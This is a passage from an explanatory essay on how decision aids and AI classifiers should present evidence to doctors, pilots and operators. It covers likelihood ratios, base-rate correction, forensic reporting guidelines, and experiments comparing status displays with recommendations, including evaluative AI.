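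Suppose such a classifier gives a patient a 90 per cent chance of bleeding, or odds of 9 to 1. Since the odds in the training data were even, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. On the day ward, where the prior odds are 1 to 99, the patient's actual chance of bleeding is about 8 per cent. A doctor who accepted the 90 per cent figure would overestimate the risk more than tenfold.

To correct the figure, one divides the reported odds by the odds in the training data and multiplies by the odds among the patients at hand. Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data, using a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10 per cent of the new cases, correcting for the true base rate raised the network's accuracy from 90.1 to 94.0 per cent. When the classes were still equally common, the correction made no difference.

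They also showed how software can estimate the new base rate without knowing which cases have the condition. It starts with the training base rate, corrects every output, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as its next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. With a true rate of 10 per cent, the method estimated 14.7 per cent, which was close enough to raise accuracy to 93.6 per cent. So a machine, too, can sometimes supply the base rate for a whole ward, but this method cannot supply information about a single patient, such as the surgeon's trouble closing an artery.

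The correction assumes that the condition looks the same in the new patients as in the old ones, and that the probabilities were right for the training data. The second assumption often fails. Elkan, who proves an equivalent formula, warns that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. David Woods similarly complained in *Cognitive Technologies* that the confidence scores of 1980s expert systems usually only ranked the possible diagnoses, but that the screen often presented them as if the distances between scores meant something. A score of 0.8 from such a system can't be read as odds of 4 to 1, and correcting for base rates doesn't fix this.

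Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing likelihood ratios. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, which pools studies of software that classifies certain spots on the lung as invasive or not, gives a ratio of 6.0 for a positive result and 0.22 for a negative one. If a patient's spot has a 20 per cent chance of being invasive before the test, a positive result raises that chance to about 59 per cent and a negative one lowers it to 5 per cent. A clinic where only 5 per cent of such spots are invasive can use the same ratio to calculate that a positive result raises the chance to about 24 per cent. The ratios may slightly overstate the software's accuracy, since the analysis found signs that small studies with poor results had gone unpublished.

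### What a yes-or-no alarm leaves out

A person who sees only a detector's flag, not its score, can't tell a case that barely passed the threshold from one that passed easily. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared two alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30 per cent of bags contained a forbidden item. One alarm showed only "danger" or "safe". The other added "warning" and "possible safe" for cases in which the system was less confident. The table gives the expected numbers for 100 bags when the system is right 70 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratios calculated from them.

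| Alarm and message | Bags with an item | Bags without | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages: danger | 21 | 21 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Two messages: safe | 9 | 49 | 0.43 | 16% |
| Four messages: danger | 9 | 4 | 5.3 | 69% |
| Four messages: warning | 12 | 17 | 1.6 | 41% |
| Four messages: possible safe | 7 | 28 | 0.58 | 20% |
| Four messages: safe | 2 | 21 | 0.22 | 9% |

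Suppose that missing an item is nine times as bad as opening a bag for nothing, so that the threshold for opening a bag is 10 per cent. With the two-message alarm, the screener should open all 100 bags, because even a "safe" bag has a 16 per cent chance of containing an item. She would do the same without the alarm. With the four-message alarm, she can let the 23 "safe" bags through.

People don't always make good use of the extra detail, though. When Zhou's system was right 90 per cent of the time, participants distinguished dangerous bags from harmless ones less well with four messages than with two, and less well than the system did by itself. At 70 and 80 per cent, the two formats did not differ reliably. This evidence is thin, because the study had only six people at each level of reliability. In a more encouraging experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, participants did a tracking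 task while monitoring a set of numbers. Alarms that showed how likely a signal was helped them divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload.

Developers also tend to discard the graded scores when they test their systems. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from major machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluated classifiers at one fixed threshold or on their top-ranked cases. It recommends measures that cover many thresholds and base rates, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. If a hospital worries more about missed cases than the testers did, it will need a different threshold, and accuracy at the testers' threshold won't show how well the detector would perform there.

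### Two detectors in series

When the machine flags a patient, the nurse usually looks at the patient herself. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models this arrangement as two detectors in series. The machine receives noisy data and raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. The person may then examine the data too before confirming or rejecting the alarm.

The monitor's and the nurse's errors are partly correlated because the same noise can affect both. If the pressure sensor hangs too high, the monitor flags a falsely low pressure, and the nurse sees the same number on the screen, so her reading adds little evidence. She would learn more by feeling the patient's hands, because that check doesn't depend on the sensor.

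Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods show that this threshold will not give the best performance for machine and person together, and that their joint performance depends heavily on how the person monitors and on her other workload. Woods adds that the machine's output works better as evidence or testimony than as a solution to accept or reject. But this evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased for or against an event, even if it is a sensitive detector.

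Suppose the bleeding monitor's makers, worried about lawsuits, lower its threshold until it catches 99 per cent of bleeds instead of 90. If the scores of bleeding and non-bleeding patients follow two bell curves of equal width, the false alarm rate rises from 5 to about 27 per cent, and the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 18 to below 4. On the day ward, the nurses get about 280 flags per 1,000 patients instead of 59, and catch roughly one more bleed. On the emergency ward, the chance that a flagged patient is bleeding falls from 82 to 47 per cent.

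Only the monitor's threshold has moved, so it separates the two groups of patients as well as before. The absence of a flag is now stronger evidence that a patient is not bleeding, because the monitor misses so few bleeds. But a nurse who goes to the bedside only when an alarm sounds makes little use of that evidence. Raising the threshold instead makes each flag strong evidence of a bleed and the absence of a flag only weak evidence against one.

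People may also give the machine's evidence too little weight. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people with a yes-or-no aid adjust their own threshold in the direction of its answer, but by less than they should. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, though in both cases people fail to weigh the aid's output by its likelihood ratio.

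### Likelihood ratios in court

Forensic institutions divide the work this way, though with human experts in the machine's place. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a standard approach for nearly sixty European laboratories, based on hypotheses and likelihood ratios. The institute has used this approach throughout its work since 2010. An expert who finds glass on a suspect's jacket would state how much more probable the finding is if he broke the window than if he did not. The court considers the other evidence and decides whether he broke it.

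In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) tells experts to make clear that they are not giving the probability that either side's account is true. Mistaking the probability of the evidence if an account is true for the probability that the account is true is the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a trace is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect left it than if somebody else did, but 100,000 men could equally well have left it. With no other evidence, the chance that it came from the suspect is only about 9 per cent. The guidance also keeps irrelevant information, such as previous convictions, from the expert.

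The regulator prefers numerical ratios when the data are good enough. When data are limited, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". An expert who has only experience to rely on gives a description in words, which nobody should convert back into a number. Makers of detectors could follow the same practice, since a ratio of 18 from forty patients deserves less confidence than one from forty thousand.

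The guidance also allows purely factual reports, within strict limits. An expert can report "I found none of the material" as fact, but not necessarily "none of the material was present", because the method could have missed some. An expert also should not issue a factual report if the reader needs to draw an inference to understand or use it. This counts against machines that report only observations. A jury that hears that fibres match, but not how common such fibres are, can't tell how much the match matters. A doctor faced with an unfamiliar pattern on a trace has the same difficulty.

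Calculating a likelihood ratio requires some interpretation, however, because somebody has to choose which alternatives to compare. If a suspect gives no account of events, the expert may be unable to evaluate the findings meaningfully. The monitor's ratio of 18 depends on a similar choice. It compares patients who are bleeding with those who are not, a group that includes patients with pain, infections or misplaced sensors. On a ward with many infections, the pattern would be more common among patients who are not bleeding, so the ratio would be lower.

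Software now calculates some likelihood ratios, particularly for DNA. Sallavaci asks in *Algorithms on Trial* whether reporting evidence this way infringes the presumption of innocence. One difficulty is that a juror applying Bayes' rule would need a prior probability of guilt, which the presumption doesn't supply. The presumption cannot mean a prior of zero, because then no evidence could change the juror's mind.

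### People who neglect base rates

The division leaves the base rate to people, who are often bad at using it. Many judge by how well the evidence fits a condition and forget how rare the condition is. A doctor who knows that the monitor flags 90 per cent of bleeds may conclude that a flagged patient has a 90 per cent chance of bleeding, when on the day ward the chance is 15 per cent. Morgan and colleagues gave 553 medical practitioners four clinical scenarios and found that they widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test. Some may have given high figures because they feared missing a disease, which would mix the costs into the probability. But if they believed their estimates from before the test, better arithmetic alone would not have corrected their estimates after it.

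A display can at least do the arithmetic. The doctor would enter a base rate of 1 in 100, and the screen would show that about 15 in 100 such patients who are flagged are bleeding. At that probability, a scan is worthwhile only if a missed bleed is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless scan. The doctor may find it easier to answer that yes-or-no question than to come up with a ratio herself.

The display could also calculate the base rate above which a flag justifies a scan. If a miss is four times as bad as a needless scan, that base rate is about 1.4 per cent. The doctor then has to decide only whether this patient's risk before the flag was above or below that figure. But few doctors can tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. If she entered 5 per cent instead of 1, the patient's calculated risk after a flag would be 49 per cent instead of 15. It would be safer to show the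 answer for a range of base rates, so that she can see when her decision depends on a guess.

A hospital could fill in the base rate from its own records and let the doctor adjust it. For an ordinary patient, this would probably be better than her unaided estimate, but her adjustment could count the same evidence twice. This would happen if she raised the base rate because the patient's pulse was racing, when the monitor had raised its flag partly for the same reason. The display should therefore list the evidence the flag is based on.

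The machine supplies the likelihood ratio, a starting base rate and the arithmetic. The person supplies the costs and whatever she knows about the patient that the records leave out. Her adjustments could still make the estimate worse, which is a serious possibility because simple formulas have outperformed experts in some studies. The hospital can check by recording the probability before and after each adjustment and comparing both with the patient's outcome.

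## Experiments on showing the situation versus recommending an action

Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine a monitor's evidence with what a doctor knows about her patient, but only experiments can show how people use a display. Since at least 1990, researchers have run experiments that show some people the situation and others a recommended action. They make both kinds of display wrong some of the time and compare the decisions people make.

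The argument under test has three premises: machines make mistakes, people catch more of those mistakes when they have to assess the situation themselves, and a status display requires this assessment while a command display lets people skip it. If all three hold, people with status displays should make fewer bad decisions when the machine is wrong. Status displays are better overall only if this benefit outweighs the loss of good advice when the machine is right.

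The first premise is uncontroversial, and the second is close to official doctrine in aviation. The FAA, America's aviation regulator, tells designers in a 2003 standard to give users an active role at any level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. More recent evidence suggests that effort matters too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. A status display at least removes the easiest option, accepting a ready-made decision.

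The third premise is the doubtful one. A pilot who has memorised one response to tailplane ice may carry it out with no more thought when the screen shows "ice on the tailplane" than when it shows the response itself.

### Aircraft, ice and targets

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people an aid for identifying aircraft and deciding whether to engage them. One group received information about the aircraft's status, another received a recommendation, and a third received both. All three did better than people without an aid. When the aid was wrong, performance dropped the least in the group that had only the status information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens drew on this result when they presented the four-stage model. But if the status information is that an aircraft is hostile, the machine has already interpreted the radar track, and the person only has to decide whether to shoot.

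The best-known comparison is the icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder. Ice on the wings or the tailplane can make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. With wing ice the pilot should lower the nose and add power, and with tailplane ice he should usually raise the nose and retract the flaps. Confusing the two makes the stall worse. Pilots cannot always see the tailplane, yet Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose project on an ice-warning system included Sarter's experiment, report that 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on sight to detect ice.

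Twenty-seven commercial pilots took part. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with none. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls, so pilots with a display could compare it with what they felt. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time.

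With both the status display and the command display, accurate information helped pilots, and wrong information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30 per cent of cases. Taking the two displays together, pilots with an aid stalled in 18 per cent of cases when it was right and 89 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm with the command display, and also when the kind of icing was unfamiliar.

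If those rates applied to every approach with ice, pilots whose aid was right 70 per cent of the time would stall on about 39 per cent of those approaches, more often than pilots without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. This figure is rough, because pilots would probably trust a better aid more and do even worse when it failed.

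The experiment supports withholding the recommendation, but it did not test a machine that only observes, because "ice on the tailplane" is a diagnosis. The planned warning system would have used a neural network to infer icing from changes in how the aircraft handled, and a pilot who could not see the tail could not have checked the diagnosis by looking. Pilots with the status display were given that diagnosis and only had to match it to a response.

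Even Sarter's team did not recommend status displays for every situation. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when the pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of a wrong action. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or when there is time to think. These conditions can conflict, for example in a stall close to the ground, where the pilot has no time to think and the wrong response could kill everyone aboard.

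Even a cue that only marks a location can mislead, because a wrong one may draw attention away from the real target. The harm should be small if the searcher looks at the cued object, rejects it and carries on as before. Suppose one of 20 objects is the target and she inspects them one by one. Without a cue, she needs 10.5 looks on average. A correct cue cuts this to one. A wrong cue raises it to 11, because she wastes one look and then needs an average of 10 more to find the target among the other 19. Even cues that were right only half the time would reduce her average to 6 looks. But a wrong cue does much more damage if she keeps staring at the cued object, mistakes it for the target or runs out of time. This matters for the principle because a cue that neither recommends nor diagnoses anything is about as close to a pure observation as a machine's output gets, yet it can still leave a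 person worse off.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared four aids in a simulation of military command, in which 18 participants chose how to engage enemy targets. One aid supplied information relevant to the choice, and the other three supported the decision itself to different degrees. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one specific decision as the best.

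The information aid's advantage depended on how reliable the aids were. When they were right 80 per cent of the time, errors did more harm with the three decision aids than with the information aid, but at 60 per cent, errors were harmful with all four. Withholding the recommendation therefore helped more when the aids were more reliable, perhaps because people had more reason to follow their advice without checking. With the less reliable aids, the information itself was wrong too often for withholding the recommendation to help as much.

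### A diagnosis without a recommendation

Manzey and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the principle, though that was not its purpose. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Whenever something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. One group of 14 had only the alarm and the readings from tanks and flow meters, which they could call up as needed. This setup is very nearly a machine that only observes, although the experimenters treated it as manual control.

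The other three groups, also of 14 students each, had an aid that named the fault. For one group, it did only that. For another, it also listed the actions to take, and for the third, it carried them out once the student had approved them. The aid named the fault correctly 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not perfect and warned them to check.

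| What the machine supplied | Ordinary faults solved | Students who got the misdiagnosed fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and readings | 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis as well | about 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | about 100% | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, recommended actions and their execution | about 100% | 5 of 14 |

The differences among the three aided groups were not statistically significant, though with 14 students in each group, only a large difference would have been. Students who had no diagnosis made the error much less often. Removing the recommendation would have prevented the error for perhaps one student in 14, and removing the diagnosis as well would have prevented it for another five. Students identified a fault in about 28 seconds with or without the recommendation, and only the group whose aid also did the repair work was faster, at about 21 seconds.

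This is better evidence for withholding interpretations than anything in the icing experiment. However, across all 19 faults, the students who received a diagnosis solved about 98 per cent, while those who did not solved about 91 per cent. On these figures, the observing machine is better only if the diagnoses are right less than about 80 per cent of the time, or if an error on a misdiagnosed fault does at least four or five times as much harm as an ordinary error. The second condition could well hold in some work. A wrong diagnosis of a rare emergency may kill a patient, whereas a slow or mistaken diagnosis of a common complaint often just means another visit.

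The students' behaviour is a problem for the second premise. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Those who followed the diagnosis spent less time on each reading than those who noticed the error. They kept checking at the same pace as when the aid was right, while the others slowed down when the readings contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. Requiring doctors to open the blood pressure chart before accepting a diagnosis would not prevent this kind of mistake.

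The students also checked less completely when checking was harder. They consulted 98 per cent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the most complex. To settle the most complex faults, they also had to intervene in the system, and those who skipped this step were mainly the students with the most automated aid.

The share of people misled by a wrong diagnosis seems to vary a great deal. It was 21 per cent in one earlier study with a similar task and 75 per cent in another. Those studies also found that people relied on the aid more if they had never seen it fail. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Hospitals and airlines might therefore get some of the benefit of an observing machine more cheaply by letting people see a diagnostic machine make mistakes during training.

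### Eighteen experiments combined

Experiments with nine or fourteen people in a group cannot settle much by themselves. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 such experiments to test whether more automation makes people perform better while it works and worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

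The meta-analysis treated one system as more automated than another if the machine took over a later stage of the work or did more of the work within a stage. For example, a monitor that diagnoses and recommends a treatment is more automated than one that only diagnoses. A monitor that diagnoses by itself but leaves the treatment open is harder to compare with one that offers a tentative diagnosis and a tentative treatment. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

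Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, and they treated conditions that did not differ significantly as tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It counts the pairs of conditions in which more automation went with better performance, subtracts the pairs in which it went with worse performance, and divides by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Tau is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. The researchers averaged the tau values across experiments.

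| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, though the workload result just missed significance and results often differed between experiments. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Because the averages are based on ranks, a significant difference of two seconds counts as much as one of two minutes, so a designer cannot use the averages to estimate how much performance she would gain or lose.

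Six of the experiments compared aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. In these, the trade-off looked much steeper. The correlation with performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers concluded that people who may have to take over from a machine should stay involved in choosing actions.

According to the meta-analysis, the danger begins when a machine recommends a treatment, such as noradrenaline, rather than when it reports a diagnosis, such as septic shock. This supports withholding recommendations, but it gives a hospital no particular reason to withhold diagnoses as well, as the principle of only observing would require.

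Even the support for withholding recommendations is weaker than −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group in Berlin. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students had to go back to working without an aid. Those who had received only diagnoses and those who had also received recommendations both controlled the oxygen supply better than they had at the start. Only the students whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than before, so the harm in that experiment appeared with automated repairs rather than with recommendations.

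A breakdown is also different from a wrong answer. In the meta-analysis, performance after a breakdown meant performance once the aid was gone and people had to do its work themselves. A pilot knows he is on his own when his display goes blank, but not when it wrongly reports ice on the wings. Errors from following wrong advice counted toward the measure of situation awareness instead, and the icing experiment contributed only to the measure of performance while the automation works. The correlation that people usually quote in support of keeping humans in the loop therefore leaves out the most vivid evidence about wrong advice.

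### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning say that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models of this kind have been of little use in predicting how professionals perform. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator.

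Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, with computer help ranging from none to a largely automatic procedure. During the test, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it. As automation increased, the crews' response was not significantly impaired, their workload did not change significantly, and their situation awareness rose.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections. The fault was in the valve and the automation kept working, so the crews with more help might be expected to cope at least as well. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were. A nurse can know that blood pressure is important without knowing that her patient's has dropped. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between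 that and anything else. Finally, the operators reported more difficulty staying in touch with the work as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these reports because the performance measures did not support them.

The original figures are in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a set of slides on four of their institute's experiments. The rise in situation awareness only just reached statistical significance, while the operators' complaints were a firmer result, so it seems odd to emphasise the rise and set aside the complaints. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

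The objection about the valve is only partly fair. Plants employ operators to deal with faults such as a stuck valve, so designers will want to know whether automation makes operators worse at this. But the experiment can't show whether people catch a machine's mistakes better when they assess the situation themselves, because the machine made no mistakes in it.

Jamieson and Skraaning report other results that point the same way. In a 2002 experiment at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. But most of the participants were engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the procedures. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help with failures. Experts identified 17 occasions on which the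 operators had probably lost track of the process, but a closer analysis did not find the decline in performance that the theory predicts.

In a study of railway signalling, *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. likewise found that workload fell as automation increased, even when the service was disrupted. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation, and an intermediate level gave much of the benefit. Here too the traffic was disrupted while the automation kept working, so the result supports the undisputed point that working automation helps people deal with disruption.

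These studies are a good reason not to apply the correlations from student experiments directly to a control room. But wrong advice can still mislead professionals. The icing experiment put professional pilots in a realistic simulator, and those given wrong information stalled far more often than those given none.

### Adding information to a recommendation

If people cannot tell when to distrust a recommendation, a designer could show what it depends on alongside it. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* tested this with 17 participants who had to reassign surveillance craft quickly during a simulated mission. They worked unaided, with an aid that recommended new routes, or with one that also displayed the state of factors affecting the recommendation's reliability. The recommendations were correct 80 per cent of the time. Correct recommendations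 improved coverage compared with working unaided. Incorrect ones reduced performance, but the extra information made up for part of the loss.

A bedside monitor could do something similar. Beside "give noradrenaline" it might show that nobody has checked the height of the pressure sensor since the nurses turned the patient, and that the software has no data from the surgical drain. The doctor would still see the recommendation first, but she would have a specific reason to doubt it. This approach conflicts with the principle that the machine should only observe, because it is based on the view that people need to assess the situation but can do so even when the machine recommends an action. The experiment does not show which approach is better, since everyone who received the extra information also received a recommendation.

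*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) compares people who received additional information alongside a recommendation with people who received the information alone. Those without a recommendation examined the information more closely, as the third premise predicts, but the information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation.

This result fits poorly with the reliability argument, which assumes that closer attention leads to better decisions. People given a recommendation may have had a definite proposal to test the information against, whereas the others had to work out for themselves what the information implied. Checking whether noradrenaline suits a patient is easier than choosing among all the possible treatments. If that is the explanation, the result might not hold for experts, who usually have a proposal of their own within seconds. As in the life-support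 experiment, people could examine the right information without drawing the right conclusion.

In most of these experiments, the experimenter also fixes how often the aid will be wrong and scatters the errors more or less at random, which makes them harder to catch than they would be at work. A participant can learn that the aid fails one time in five, but not when. Errors at work tend to have causes. A nurse who has used the same monitor for a year may know that it reads low after a patient has been turned and gives false alarms when the patient shivers, so she can distrust it then and rely on it otherwise. The surveillance experiment let people do this on their first day by displaying the conditions under which the advice was likely to be wrong.

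## Machine-learning systems that show evidence instead of giving advice

Most of the aids in these experiments were simple, and the experimenters decided when the aids would fail. A classifier trained on thousands of patients is harder to judge, because doctors usually can't check how it reached a result. Developers therefore began to attach explanations to its recommendations, such as a list of the readings that had most influenced the result. They hoped that doctors would then follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviewed the evidence and found that explanations often had little effect on decisions. Many people gave them little attention, and even an explanation with no useful information could make people overconfident.

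Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternatives you suggest, but rarely offers an opinion. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three people chose Bluster. He calls software that behaves like Prudence "evaluative AI".

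### Evidence for and against the doctor's own ideas

Suppose two monitors track the patient whose blood pressure fell during the night after abdominal surgery. One diagnoses septic shock and explains why, and the other works as Miller proposes.

| | Diagnosis with an explanation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor tries to explain | Why the software chose septic shock | Why the pressure fell |
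| Where the hypotheses come from | The software, which offers one | The doctor, perhaps with a shortlist from the software |
| What evidence the screen shows | Readings that support septic shock | Readings for and against any hypothesis she selects |
| What happens if she disagrees | She rejects the diagnosis and gets little further help | She selects bleeding instead and sees the evidence on that |

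With the first monitor, the doctor must judge the software's reasoning as well as the patient's condition. Hiding the diagnosis for thirty seconds, or until she has made her own, doesn't change this much. Miller describes this delay as Bluster pausing before stating an opinion, since the explanation still covers only the software's answer.

Miller emphasizes evidence against a hypothesis. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence that it was wrong.

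His own example is a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. The screen highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which shows evidence for and against each diagnosis in images of skin lesions.

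Such a tool leaves the final diagnosis to the doctor, but it does more than observe. Presenting the bleeding as evidence for a carcinoma is an interpretation, and so is choosing the shortlist. A doctor in a hurry may never open the other four diagnoses.

Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence as well, and that his approach will probably take more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also accepts that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI for fairly serious, infrequent decisions when the person responsible has time to explore. A specialist's clinic might meet these conditions, but a nurse caring for twelve patients on a night shift hardly would.

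### A test with house prices

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built and tested a version of evaluative AI. Their software calculates the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For example, a fever might be four times as probable in patients with septic shock as in those without it, and cold hands half as probable. The fever then has a weight of 1.4, which supports the diagnosis, and cold hands have a weight of −0.7, which counts against it. The weights add up to 0.7, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. Adding the weights is only correct if the signs are independent. Low blood pressure and a fast pulse tend to occur together, so adding their weights would count some of the same evidence twice.

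The experiment used houses instead of patients. The researchers asked 302 people without special expertise to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the classifier's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices. The researchers had chosen the houses so that the classifier's prediction was wrong for half of them.

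| What the software added | Agreed with the classifier when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The group shown evidence for all three prices had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups, and took no longer. Hiding the prediction and showing only the evidence for it worked badly, because people couldn't tell which price the evidence was supposed to support and often ignored it.

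Testing with a classifier that is wrong half the time favours withholding its prediction. People who saw the evidence for all three prices agreed with about 21 percentage points fewer of the wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction, but they also disagreed with about 7 points more of the right ones. If half of those who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the correct price, showing the evidence would produce more right answers only while the classifier was right less than about 61 per cent of the time. If all of them did, the limit would be about 76 per cent. Both limits are rough, since people would probably rely more on a better classifier, but few hospitals would buy one that was right only three-quarters of the time.

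People could also work out the hidden prediction by adding up the weights of evidence on display. The classifier had learned from equal numbers of cheap, medium and expensive houses, so it predicted whichever price category had the greatest total weight. In a second experiment, in which 95 people explained their choices, the evidence about one house favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everybody chose medium, but the price was high. When a model is wrong, its evidence can mislead people much as its recommendation would. No group saw the six facts alone, so the experiment can't show whether the weights were more useful than plain observations.

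### Learning from information without a recommendation

Some of the interest in withholding recommendations came from research on learning. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, and participants sometimes had help on the second from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers measured learning by comparing answers to the first and third questions.

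Help always improved the immediate choice. But after seeing a recommendation with an explanation, people later achieved only 21 per cent of the possible improvement, slightly more than the 19 per cent they achieved after being told only whether their answer was right. They did no better when they had to choose before seeing the recommendation. When they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer, they achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 14 per cent with no help. A repeat of the experiment with new participants confirmed the result. Gajos and Mamykina think that people engaged more deeply with the information when they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

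If so, leaving out recommendations might protect against deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on a machine to do the work. But the simulated AI never made a mistake, little depended on the answers, and the experiments measured learning only within one short session. People who enjoy hard thinking also gained more from the explanations than people who don't. And showing the explanation "avocados are a significant source of fat" beside two meals, only one of which contains avocado, comes close to giving the answer, because the software has already picked out the one fact that matters.

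Dey and colleagues, whom Gajos and Mamykina cite, tested a navigation display that comes closer to pure observation. It showed people where they were on a map, while a second display added recommendations in the form of arrows showing when and where to turn. People found their way equally well with both, but learned significantly more about the area without the arrows. However, a wrong turn is easier to correct than a wrong choice of drug.

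### Hints before the emergency

Pilots who can't reach their destination have to choose another airport, often quickly. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of supporting this choice with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, in four groups of eight. One group got up to three recommended airports once an emergency began. Another had a table of nearby airports throughout the flight, with possible problems such as a wet runway marked in yellow or red, but no recommendations. A third group had the marked table during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The last group had only a plain table once the emergency began.

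In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which had good weather and good connections to Hamburg. But it had no data on traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading to Hanover too. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. All eight pilots in each group with AI support thought of airports themselves, for example by asking which ones the airline preferred. Five of the eight with recommendations also considered the airports at the top of the list, compared with one of the eight who had only hints.

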